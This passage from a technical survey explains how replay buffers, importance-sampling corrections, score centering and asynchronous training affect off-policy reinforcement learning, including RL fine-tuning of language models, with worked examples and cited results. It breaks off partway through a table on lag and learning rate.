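Very small buffers can make training fail. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) reduced the buffers of three standard methods for simulated robots to a single transition, and all three failed catastrophically. One of them, PPO, is an on-policy method whose buffer normally contains only a recent batch, so the lack of old data can't explain its failure. Updates from single transitions are very noisy. The paper's own method, AVG, controls this noise by rescaling its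 inputs, features and errors, and it learned well without a buffer. Deep reinforcement learning can therefore work without old data, but without a buffer the updates have to be stabilized another way.

### Prioritized replay

With uniform sampling, the learner influences the data only through how it acts. Prioritized replay adds another channel, because the learner's errors determine which stored transitions it trains on. Schaul and colleagues draw transition $i$ with probability

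$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \text{a small constant},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the Q-learning target and the current estimate. With $\alpha = 0$, sampling is uniform. With $\alpha = 0.6$, their setting for this version, a transition with an error of 2 comes up about six times as often as one with an error of 0.1. New transitions start with the highest priority so that the learner trains on each at least once. In Atari, adding prioritized replay to DQN improved the results on 41 of 49 games.

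With prioritized replay, two networks with identical buffers would train on different data. The learner also affects its training data much sooner through priorities than through the buffer's contents. A transition from 200,000 updates ago can have a priority that the learner set recently, although the algorithm only updates a priority when it replays that transition.

Prioritized sampling normally changes the solution that the learner converges to, even on a fixed dataset. To correct for this, Schaul and colleagues multiply each update by $(N P(i))^{-\beta}$, where $N$ is the number of stored transitions and $P(i)$ is the probability of sampling transition $i$, and rescale these weights so that the largest is 1. At $\beta = 1$, the weights cancel the sampling preference on average, up to the overall step size, and the learner's errors mainly affect the noise in the updates. But $\beta$ starts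 at 0.4 or 0.5 and reaches 1 only at the end of training, so for most of the run the errors also influence the expected update.

### The deadly triad

Q-learning from a buffer combines off-policy data, bootstrapped targets, and function approximation, in which one set of parameters computes the values of many situations. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this combination the deadly triad. It can make the estimates grow without limit.

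van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate this with an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. There are two situations, no rewards, and a single parameter $w$. The estimated values are $w$ and $2w$, so $w = 0$ is correct. The first situation always leads to the second. An update there moves $w$ in proportion to $\gamma \cdot 2w - w$, which is $0.8w$ for $\gamma = 0.9$. This pushes $w$ away from zero, because raising the first estimate also raises the target.

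Suppose the second situation repeats nine times in ten and otherwise ends the game. An update there contributes $-0.76w$ on average. On-policy data contains ten visits to the second situation for each visit to the first, so the total is $0.8w - 7.6w = -6.8w$, and $w$ shrinks to zero. If the training data contains both situations equally often, the total is $+0.04w$, and $w$ grows forever. The recorded transitions are accurate in both cases, and only their proportions differ.

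To find out how often this happens in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on each of 57 Atari games. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set $\gamma = 0.99$, so no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, estimates exceeded that limit in 61 per cent of runs. They often passed a million, but they never became infinite and typically came back down. Runs were most stable when a separate, occasionally updated copy of the network computed the value in the target. Longer $n$-step returns also helped, since they rely less on estimates. Stronger prioritization, which replays transitions with large errors more often, made runs less stable.

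### Missing corrective feedback

The tandem experiments suggested that a learner needs to act on its own mistakes to fix them. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback. A learner that overrates an action chooses it, observes the result and lowers its estimate. The paper shows that this correction works when the target is the actual reward, as in a bandit problem, but can fail when the target is bootstrapped.

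Their example is a game shaped like a tree, with seven situations and rewards only at the ends of the branches. Every game passes through the root, but each end comes up much less often. The errors start at the ends, where there is little data, and spread to the root through the targets. More visits to the root don't help, because its targets are wrong. Shared parameters make the errors worse, since correcting one value can spoil another. Updating the ends first and then working back to the root solves the problem in a few rounds. An older method, prioritized sweeping, is similar. As Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* describes it, when the value of a situation changes, the method raises the priority of the situations that lead to it.

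Kumar and colleagues also proved that, in some problems with $2^H$ situations, Q-learning needs on the order of $\gamma^{-H}$ rounds of exact updates, whether it trains on data from the latest policy or on a buffer of data from all past policies. This number grows exponentially with $H$, but slowly when the discount factor $\gamma$ is near 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is only about 10 when $H$ is 229.

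In experiments on small problems where the algorithm had every possible transition and only the proportions varied, training on the latest policy's data could settle on a poor solution. A replay buffer made this less common, but learning was still unstable, and performance sometimes dropped after the policy had become nearly optimal. The paper's remedy, DisCor, gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. On a benchmark of ten robot tasks and on several single tasks, its final success rate was 50 per cent higher than that of SAC, a standard method with a uniform buffer. The learner in the tandem experiments needed data from its own play, but these results show that such data isn't always enough.

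### Replay for language models

GRPO normally uses each answer for one update and then discards it. Generating the answers can take around 80 per cent of training time, a figure *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites, so reusing them is attractive. GRPO weights each answer using actual rewards instead of bootstrapped estimates, so the deadly triad does not apply, but old answers still bias the policy gradient.

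*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (2026) found that a well-designed buffer can greatly reduce the compute spent on writing answers without hurting the final model. *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a summary of that paper, puts the saving at up to 40 per cent and attributes it to how processors are divided between writing and training. If six processors write answers and two train, the total compute per update is proportional to $1 + 6/2 = 4$. With five writing and three training, it is $1 + 5/3 \approx 2.7$, a third less, and training reuses answers from the buffer to make up for the smaller number being written. In the paper's theory, for a given maximum age, the best number of uses per answer grows with the square root of the relative compute needed to write one, so if writing takes four times as much compute, each answer should be used twice as often.

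How one reuses the answers matters a great deal. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) deleted answers more than 10 training steps old, kept all fresh answers in every batch, and added half as many old ones. They favoured old answers with large GRPO weights, such as a rare correct answer to a hard question. For comparison, a simpler method drew whole groups at random from a pool of old and fresh answers. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

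| Model | No replay | Simple replay | Yoo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.2% | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.9% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 26.9% | 29.4% |

The largest gain, for the 4B model, is also the least certain, because its results varied by about two points between the three runs. A single run with an 8B model showed no gain. In single runs with the 1.7B model, age limits of 1 and 10 steps gave nearly the same average accuracy, 16.5 and 16.6 per cent. A limit of 60 steps gave 15.3 per cent, worse than no replay.

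The replay buffers of Yoo and colleagues and of DQN are closer in length as shares of a run than as counts of updates. Yoo and colleagues trained for 200 steps, and their buffer covered the last 10, or 5 per cent. DQN's buffer covers the last 250,000 updates, or 1 million transitions, which is 2 per cent of an Atari run of 50 million transitions.

Tian and colleagues set a stricter limit. Old answers made up at most half of a batch, came from a model at most one version old, and counted half as much as new ones, so they contributed up to a third of the gradient, all else being equal. Their system processed training data up to 2.06 times as fast as existing systems and reached similar rewards, though part of the speedup came from better scheduling. When they simply reused a fixed share of the previous step's answers, learning was slower and the final model was worse.

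Other reported gains vary widely. *RePO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) improved on GRPO by 18.4 points with one 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 4.1 points with Qwen3-1.7B, using 15 per cent more computation. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes POPO, which replaces groups that give no learning signal with old ones from a buffer. POPO used about 30 per cent of the answer budget of methods that write extra answers, and matched their results. *Le Critique* (2026) uses a buffer to train a value network for language models, using each rollout at most twice, compared with an average of eight times in DQN.

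In some of these methods, the current model also affects which old answers it trains on. For each old question it revisits, *ExGRPO* (2025) picks the stored answer that the current model is least uncertain about. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) rejects answers if the current policy has drifted too far from the one that wrote them. Older answers failed this test more often, but some of the newest failed too, so age is only a rough guide to how far off-policy an answer is. Yoo and colleagues' method, by contrast, keeps the priorities from when the model wrote the answers, because updating them would require a new group of answers.

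### The dependence that remains

If a replay buffer discards old data, the learner still influences what it trains on, but the buffer delays that influence and averages it over many versions of the policy. As in the coin example, the learner then reaches the same endpoint as with fresh data. When several endpoints are possible, however, a buffer can change which one the learner reaches, as any lag can, because a brief change in the policy affects only a small share of the data.

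If the buffer never discards anything, data from the first tenth of a run still makes up a tenth of the total at the end. In the coin example, a learner that starts from zero and retrains on all its past data is at 0.219 after ten rounds, short of the endpoint of 0.222. It would eventually reach the endpoint, because each early version's share of the data keeps shrinking, but a real run may end first.

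Some designers keep early data on purpose. *ARROW* (2026), a method for learning several tasks in sequence, splits its buffer between the latest 262,000 observations and an equally large random sample of the whole history, so that the learner doesn't forget earlier tasks. The early data's share still falls as the history grows. Only data that keeps a constant share, such as a set of human demonstrations that fills half of each batch, moves the endpoint, as the fixed data did in the coin example.

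## Importance-sampling corrections

A replay buffer holds actions in the proportions in which older policies, called behaviour policies, chose them. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to actions that the learner takes more often than the behaviour policy did, and less weight to the others. The weighted average of the same records can then match what the learner's own data would have given.

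### Reweighting another policy's data

Let $f(a)$ be whatever the update averages over actions, such as the reward times the gradient of the log-probability. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[f(a)] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,f(a) = \sum_a \pi_\phi(a)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_\phi(a)}\,f(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\phi}\big[w(a)\,f(a)\big].$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $\pi_\phi(a)$, so the behaviour policy must give nonzero probability to every action the learner might take. The fraction $w(a) = \pi_\theta(a)/\pi_\phi(a)$ is the importance ratio.

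Take again the learner that picks action A (reward 1) and action B (reward 0.5) equally often, with data from a policy that picks A only a tenth of the time. Without a correction, the average update was $-0.175$, which favours the worse action. The ratios are $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for A and $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ for B. With these weights, the average update is

$$0.1 \times 5 \times 1 \times 0.5 \;-\; 0.9 \times \tfrac{5}{9} \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.125,$$

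which is exactly the on-policy value.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. A tenth of the records now carries half of the total weight, so a lot depends on how many of them a batch happens to contain. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise estimate. In the example it is about $1/(0.9 \times 0.56^2 + 0.1 \times 5^2) = 36$ per cent of the batch.

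For a rollout with several choices, the ratio is the product of the ratios for each choice. With ten independent choices like this one, the effective share falls to $0.36^{10}$, or about 0.004 per cent, so 100,000 rollouts are equivalent to about four from the learner itself. Rollouts with five As and five Bs make up a quarter of what the learner produces but only 0.15 per cent of the data, so each has a weight of 165.

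Language models write answers of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), so even tiny differences per token between the model being trained and the one that generated the data can greatly reduce the effective sample size. If each token reduced it by 1 per cent, a 1,000-token answer would leave about 0.004 per cent of the original sample size.

A falling effective sample size can precede a collapse in training. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using answers from a version of the model ten updates old. The effective sample size collapsed, then the learner moved sharply away from the policy that had written the answers and its accuracy dropped, even though they had capped each answer's ratio at 8. Their remedy includes scaling the learning rate with the square root of the effective share, so a batch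 with a quarter of the effective share of an on-policy batch gets half the step size.

### Truncation

Most practical methods cap the ratio, which reduces the noise but brings back some bias. Capping it at 2 in the two-action example doubles the effective share to 72 per cent, but the average update becomes $0.1 \times 2 \times 0.5 - 0.125 = -0.025$, which favours the worse action again. Subtracting a baseline of 0.75, the learner's average reward, changes the update to $0.0875$, which favours the better action. With exact ratios, the baseline would not change the average update.

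V-trace, a method that Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *IMPALA*, applies truncated ratios to value estimates. For a recorded run of $n$ steps that starts in situation $s_0$, the new target for its value is

$$V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \Big(\prod_{i<t} c_i\Big)\,\rho_t\,\big(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big),$$

with $\rho_t = \min(\bar\rho, w_t)$ and $c_i = \min(\bar c, w_i)$. Each term in the sum is an error in the current estimates. The factor $\rho_t$ corrects for the action taken at that step, and the product of the $c_i$ corrects for the actions that led there.

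Espeholt and colleagues proved that the cap $\bar c$ changes only how fast the estimates converge, while the cap $\bar\rho$ changes the values they converge to. When the values are stored in a table, the estimates converge to the values of a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to $\min(\bar\rho\,\pi_\phi(a), \pi_\theta(a))$. With $\bar\rho = 1$ in the two-action example, that policy picks A 17 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the behaviour policy and 50 per cent for the learner. Its average reward is 0.583, so V-trace would underestimate the learner's true value of 0.75.

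### Clipping in PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and its descendant GRPO limit the ratio differently. They usually take several gradient steps on each batch of rollouts, so the learner moves away from the policy that produced them. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, write out the GRPO objective, which for each token is

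$$\min\big(w\,\hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big).$$

Here $\hat A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than its group's average. The clip function moves $w$ to the nearest end of the range if $w$ falls outside it.

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. In the two-action example with a baseline of 0.75, A has a positive advantage and a ratio of 5, while B has a negative advantage and a ratio of 0.56, so both drop out and the learner gets no update from these data. It has gone from picking A 10 per cent of the time to 50 per cent, and the clip prevents it from going further on the same batch. If the probability of picking A had instead fallen to 5 per cent, which is the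 wrong direction, both actions would still contribute and push it back up. Clipping mainly limits how far the learner can move, whereas an exact ratio would correct the proportions in the data.

The way importance ratios are limited matters a great deal. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 47.3 per cent without ratios, 48.1 per cent with unlimited token ratios, 49.1 per cent with GRPO's clip, and 54.4 per cent with CISPO, which caps large ratios but lets every token contribute to the gradient.

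### One ratio per token or per answer

The exact correction for an answer multiplies the ratios of all its tokens and applies the product to the whole answer. GRPO instead weights each token by its own ratio. This avoids enormous products, but as Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, the text before and after each token still occurs in the behaviour policy's proportions. GSPO, another common method, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which stays moderate for long answers but isn't the exact correction either.

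Li, Li and colleagues show that the difference between the token-level gradient and the exact one is at most proportional to $e^D - 1$, where $D$ is the sum of $|\log w|$ over the answer's tokens. For 1,000 tokens whose ratios are each 0.1 per cent above 1, this factor is 1.7. At 1 per cent above 1, it is about 21,000. This is a worst case, but it shows why token ratios are a good approximation only when the two policies are very close.

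Token ratios can still lead to the right policy if the objective has a suitable penalty. Bai and colleagues penalize departures from a fixed reference policy, and each token's penalty counts departures at that token and all later ones. They prove that the average update is then zero only at the best policy for the penalized objective, whatever mixture of old policies generated the answers. The proof assumes that the old policies cover every possible token and that the learner can adjust each probability separately. A practical version had higher average accuracy than GRPO in all seven off-policy comparisons, by up to 2.6 percentage points. When the behaviour policy was refreshed only every 64 updates, CISPO and an unclipped policy gradient, which both used importance ratios, collapsed with the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models.

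### Training-inference mismatch

Runs that look on-policy are usually slightly off-policy. Developers use one program, the inference engine, to write answers quickly, and another, the trainer, to compute gradients. The two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, even with identical parameters. One reason is rounding. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where $(0.5+0.5)+2$ equals 3 but $0.5+(0.5+2)$ equals 2. The two programs can therefore get different results if they add the same numbers in different orders. Quantization, which stores the engine's numbers with fewer bits to save time and memory, widens the gap.

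In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mismatch matters by itself. They built an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and trained a 30-billion-parameter model with one gradient step per batch so that there was no other source of off-policy data. After step 280, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 with an ordinary engine, but kept rising to 0.753 with the exact one.

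PPO's clip does little about the engine's error. Many implementations recompute the old probabilities in the trainer, so the ratio compares the trainer's new probabilities with its old ones and leaves out the error. Using the engine's probabilities instead puts the error into the ratio, but Zhong and colleagues found that training still deteriorated. They came close to the exact engine's results by capping the ratio between the trainer's and the engine's probabilities and discarding answers with a large total mismatch. However, *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that truncating or discarding large ratios sometimes only delayed the collapse.

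A single cap on the ratio also treats tokens unequally. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the mismatch shifts a token's log-odds, and that the size of this shift varies much less with the model's confidence than the ratio does. If the log-odds rise by 1, the ratio is 2.7 for a token with a probability of 1 per cent, but 1.006 for one with a probability of 99 per cent. A cap of 2 therefore limits only the unlikely token. Yu and colleagues cap the shift in log-odds instead, which sets a tighter limit on the ratio for tokens the model is confident about.

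### Drift and signal

Such small errors can ruin reinforcement learning, which is puzzling because supervised fine-tuning is stable on answers from a completely different model. Marek and Ryabinin note that the policy gradient becomes supervised fine-tuning if correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and the policy that writes the answers never changes. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, using answers from a copy with slightly altered parameters, and varied both the rewards and whether the policy writing the answers changed.

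Offline training was stable only when the rewards were non-negative. Online training, by contrast, was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0, and most stable when the group's average reward was subtracted, which makes some rewards negative. Offline, negative rewards cause instability, which filtered imitation avoids by dropping the failures. An online learner soon stops producing bad answers, so its instability must have another cause.

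Marek and Ryabinin explain it with a thought experiment in which every answer gets a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. On-policy, the average update is zero because probabilities sum to one, so the gradients of the log-probabilities, called scores, cancel when the learner's own probabilities weight them. If another policy produces the data, the scores no longer cancel. In the two-action example, the score is 0.5 for A and $-0.5$ for B, so the average update is $0.1 \times 0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = -0.4$, and the learner moves towards B only because B is common in the data.

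For any rewards, the average update at a given point in an answer splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}[R]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}[s]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_\phi}(R,\,s)}_{\text{signal}},$$

where $s$ is the score of the next token and $R$ the reward that eventually follows. The signal depends on which tokens lead to higher rewards. The drift depends only on the average reward, and when that is positive, it makes the learner imitate the behaviour policy. With the original rewards of 1 and 0.5, the average reward in the data is 0.55, so the drift is $0.55 \times (-0.4) = -0.22$ and the signal is $0.045$. The signal favours A, but the drift is larger, which is why the uncorrected update of $-0.175$ has the wrong sign.

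Imitating a fixed policy is harmless because it ends once the learner matches that policy. An inference engine, however, runs a copy of the learner with a persistent error, and developers keep refreshing the copy. Suppose A and B always earn the same reward, the learner picks each half the time, and each new copy picks A one percentage point less often than the learner does when the copy is made. If developers never refresh the first copy, the learner settles at 49 per cent. If they refresh it each time the learner catches up, the copy falls to 48 per cent, then 47, and eventually A disappears.

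Subtracting the group's average reward shrinks the drift but doesn't remove it, because the advantages average to zero over a group of answers but not at each point within an answer. At a point that is likely to lead to a correct answer, the expected advantage is positive and the drift pulls the learner towards the behaviour policy, while after a mistake the expected advantage is negative and the drift pushes the learner away. The theory doesn't fully explain why purely positive rewards did worst online, because purely negative rewards also cause drift, in the opposite direction.

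### Score centering

Score centering subtracts the average score under the behaviour policy, so that $s$ becomes $s - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}[s]$. This removes the drift and leaves only the signal. In the two-action example, the update becomes $0.045$, which has the right direction but is only about a third of the on-policy value, because A is still rare in the data.

An exact ratio also removes the drift, but its weight depends on which token the engine picked, which adds noise, and capping the weight brings some drift back. The score-centering correction is the same whichever token was picked. Calculating it exactly requires the engine's probabilities for every possible token, which would take up about 20 terabytes for a batch of 1,024 long answers. Marek and Ryabinin store only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each point and estimate the rest from the trainer's probabilities.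 This matched the exact version in all their tests, and run times were within 1 per cent of those for the other methods.

A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained stably only with score centering, alone or combined with ratios, under the largest artificial error in the engine's parameters. In a 30-billion-parameter model, an 8-bit floating-point engine did not harm training, and even the uncorrected policy gradient reached 58 per cent training accuracy. With the harshest quantization, score centering reached 30 per cent, truncated ratios 12 per cent and every other method less than 5 per cent. Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch severe so that differences between methods would appear in short runs. They expect milder mismatch to cause the same problems over longer runs, but they didn't test this directly.

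Score centering alone is less suited to data from an old version of the learner. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared a quantized engine with one that kept the starting parameters throughout a 40-update run. The table gives the final test accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model that started at 8.2 per cent.

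| Correction | Quantized engine | Engine with old parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated ratios | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Truncated ratios and score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| On-policy training, for comparison | 46.5% | 46.5% |

The quantization error stayed about the same size throughout training, so removing its drift was enough. The effect of old parameters grew with every update. It also changed the signal, because the covariance came from the old policy's proportions. Errors in one update then made the next mismatch larger. PPO did badly with old parameters because the clip compared the learner with its own state just before each batch, which left out most of the lag. In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, where the ratio used the engine's probabilities, PPO collapsed under quantization but not with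 old parameters.

### Accepting tokens and doing without ratios

Li, Li and colleagues look for tokens in old data that can count as on-policy. Their method is based on rejection sampling, which turns samples from one distribution into samples from another by discarding some of them. It accepts each token with probability $w/M$, where $M$ is the largest ratio among the possible tokens. In the two-action example, $M = 5$, so the method accepts every A and, on average, one B in nine. The accepted actions are then about half A and half B, which matches the learner's policy.

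The method gives accepted tokens a weight of 1 and leaves the others with their usual ratio. Li, Li and colleagues state that this introduces no bias, but that is true only for the accepted tokens on their own. In the example, the weight of A falls from 5 to 1 because the test always accepts it, and without a baseline the average update becomes $-0.086$ instead of $0.125$. The method seems to work more like another way of limiting large ratios, but it still raised GRPO's average on the mathematics tests from 49.1 to 52.6 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 51.3 to 57.7 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter one.

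Other methods don't try to make old data look on-policy. They aim for a policy defined relative to the behaviour policy, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\phi(y)} - \hat A(y)\Big)^2\Big]$$

over whole answers $y$. The ratio appears here as something to adjust, and it doesn't multiply the gradient, so one rare answer can't dominate an update through an enormous weight. An answer with a high advantage should become more likely than it was under the behaviour policy, by an amount that $\beta$ controls.

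Sakhi and colleagues show that this works when the target is less extreme than it looks. The KL-penalized objective behind DPO multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{\hat A/\beta}$, up to a constant. In the squared objective, the multiplier $x$ satisfies $\log x + \tau x = \hat A/\beta$, where $\tau$ depends on how the advantages are centred. If $\hat A/\beta = 5$, the exponential rule gives a multiplier of 148, while the squared objective with $\tau = 1$ gives 3.7. If the advantages are centred too low, $\tau$ becomes negative and the target is more extreme than the exponential one.

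That happens with the advantage formula in the theory behind OAPL, an existing method. Sakhi and colleagues replaced it with the reward minus the group average plus $\beta$, which guarantees that $\tau$ is at least 1. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on answers from versions of the model that were 32, 128 and 256 updates old. Their method stayed stable at all three lags, while OAPL became unstable.

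### What reweighting can restore

With exact ratios, the average update no longer depends on which policy produced the data, so in the earlier notation $H(\theta,\phi) = H(\theta,\theta)$ for every behaviour policy that covers the learner's actions. Without a correction, training on the fixed dataset with 10 per cent A stopped at a policy that picked A 18 per cent of the time. With exact ratios, the same dataset gives an average update of $0.5\,p_\theta(1-p_\theta)$, so the probability of A climbs towards 1, as it does on-policy. GRPO removes the dependence on the behaviour policy only approximately. In the version that Song and colleagues analyze, the ratios apply to single tokens, and the advantages still come from groups of answers sampled from the old policy.

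Importance sampling cannot correct for an action that the behaviour policy never took, because the data does not contain its result. If every record in the dataset shows B, the average update is $-0.5\,p_\theta(1-p_\theta)$, which makes A less likely whether its true reward is 1 or 100. Very rare actions cause nearly the same problem. If the behaviour policy picks A once in 1,000 choices, a batch of 100 has a 90 per cent chance of containing no A, and in the remaining batches each A has a weight of 500.

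Li, Zhou and Lan observed a failure of this kind in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They combined a clipped ratio with centering and refreshed the engine's parameters whenever the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below half. The model reached 51.9 per cent test accuracy, against 57.6 per cent for on-policy training. Without the refreshes, two of three runs collapsed below their starting accuracy. In the collapsed models' own answers, about 90 per cent of the divergence from the starting policy was on tokens to which that policy gave a probability below 0.1 per cent. The stale engine almost never wrote such tokens, so the corrections had almost no examples of them to act on, and the collapsed models looked normal when measured on the engine's answers.

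Reweighting makes the updates depend on the learner, and on average they can match on-policy updates exactly. The data still don't depend on the learner, because two learners that reweight the same dataset have the same records. Reweighting gives the learner more influence than most offline learners have, but this influence weakens as its policy moves away from the one that collected the data. In the two-action example, the effective sample size is 36 per cent of the dataset when the learner picks A half the time, and 12 per cent when it picks A 90 per cent of the time. A learner that collected new data would instead have more records of A as it picked A more often.

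## Asynchronous training and training in a few large rounds

Reweighting cannot supply rollouts that the old policy never produced, so a learner eventually needs new data. The simplest schedule is synchronous. The current model generates a batch of answers, training starts when the last answer is finished, and generation resumes after the update. Suppose eight inference engines each generate one answer, and seven finish in one minute while the last takes four. The engines are busy for only 11 of the 32 available engine-minutes.

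Asynchronous training generates answers and updates the model in parallel. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured 97 seconds per update for synchronous training on six processors, and 26 seconds when four of the processors generated answers while the other two trained the model. The drawback is that the answers come from older versions of the model.

The design is older than reinforcement learning for language models. In IMPALA, the 2018 system that introduced V-trace, many actors played games and sent records of them to a central learner, which used importance ratios to correct for the lag. Noukhovitch and colleagues later applied the idea to RLHF. AReaL, a 2025 system for reasoning models, lets answer generation and training each run at its own pace. Both AReaL and PipelineRL can load new parameters into an engine in the middle of an answer, so one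 answer can come from several versions of the model.

### Lag while generating and lag while waiting

Suppose the trainer is at version 100 when an engine starts a 1,000-token answer. The engine generates 400 tokens with version 100, then loads version 103 and generates the other 600. By the time the answer is finished, the trainer is at version 104. The answer then waits in a pool until the trainer uses it at version 109.

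Li and colleagues split the average lag of such an answer into two parts:

$$\bar k = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c - v_t)}_{\text{while generating}} + \underbrace{(j - c)}_{\text{while waiting}}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $v_t$ is the version that generated token $t$, $c$ is the trainer's version when the answer was finished, and $j$ is the trainer's version when it uses the answer. In the example, the lag from generating is $(400 \times 4 + 600 \times 1)/1000 = 2.2$ updates and the lag from waiting is 5 updates, for a total of 7.2.

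Long answers gain more lag while generating, and it is hard to reduce that lag without interrupting them. Waiting lag depends on the size of the pool. If 96 groups of answers are waiting and each update uses 12, a new group waits about 8 updates. If the trainer is already constantly busy, a larger pool makes every answer older without speeding up training.

The paper's method, PACE, discards finished answers when the pool is too full. With 96 groups in the pool and a target of 48, it aims to reject half. It ranks answers by their waiting lag plus a fraction of their generation lag. The fraction is small if the updated model still gives similar probabilities to the part already written, so a long answer isn't rejected just for being long. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, at each run's best evaluation within 300 updates.

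| Training | 8B model | 4B model with a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Filter ranked by weighted generation lag only | 36.2% | 44.2% |
| Filter ranked by total lag | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

The size of the pool determines how much all three filters reject. For the 8B model, rejecting that much helped only when the ranking included waiting lag. With the code tool, even a ranking without waiting lag recovered most of the loss. PACE took at most 28 seconds per update, so filtering kept most of the speed of asynchronous training.

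### Lag limits in practice

Many systems also set a hard limit. According to Li and colleagues, AReaL restricts how far answer generation can run ahead of training and trains on the oldest answers first. DORA keeps a limited window of model versions and moves it forward only once the trainer has received every answer from the oldest version.

*RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two settings in Apple's system. One is how many versions pass before the engines reload the parameters, and the other is how old an answer the trainer will accept. Setting both to 1 gives on-policy training. A reload interval of 1 and an age limit of 2 allow data one step old, and removing the age limit allows data of any age. Apple usually reloads every 16 versions and accepts answers up to 32 versions old.

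Long answers tend to be the oldest when they finish, so a strict age limit discards them more often and biases training towards short ones. For this reason, He, Jin and colleagues (2026) exclude such limits from their theory in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*.

The limits also vary. ReFlow, from the section on replay buffers, accepts answers one version old, while a system described below trains on answers up to 1,024 updates old. The number of updates alone doesn't determine how much the policy being trained differs from the one that generated the answers.

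### Lag and learning rate

The distance between the learner and the policy that wrote its data is the sum of the updates in between:

$$\theta_t - \phi_t = \sum_{i=t-k}^{t-1} \eta\,u_i,$$

where $k$ is the lag, $\eta$ the learning rate and $u_i$ the step that the optimizer proposes at update $i$. Optimizers such as AdamW divide each gradient by a running measure of its size, so the length of a step depends mainly on $\eta$. A lag of 16 at one learning rate therefore allows about as much movement as a lag of 8 at twice that rate. Direction matters too. Sixteen equal steps in the same direction cover 16 step lengths, but sixteen in unrelated directions cover only about 4.

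Song and colleagues studied this trade-off in GRPO with only the usual clip to correct for lag. Every $S$ updates, they refreshed the policy that generates the answers, so its lag rises from 0 to $S-1$ and then returns to 0. They proved, under local smoothness assumptions, that the resulting error in the expected update is at most proportional to $k\eta$. In the notation of the section on measuring dependence, this error is $H(\theta,\phi) - H(\theta,\theta)$.

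They then trained two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows the number of updates before the training reward collapsed. This number was the same for both models.

| Refresh interval $S$ | $\eta = 10^{-6}$ | $\eta = 5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $\eta = 2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $\eta = 10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
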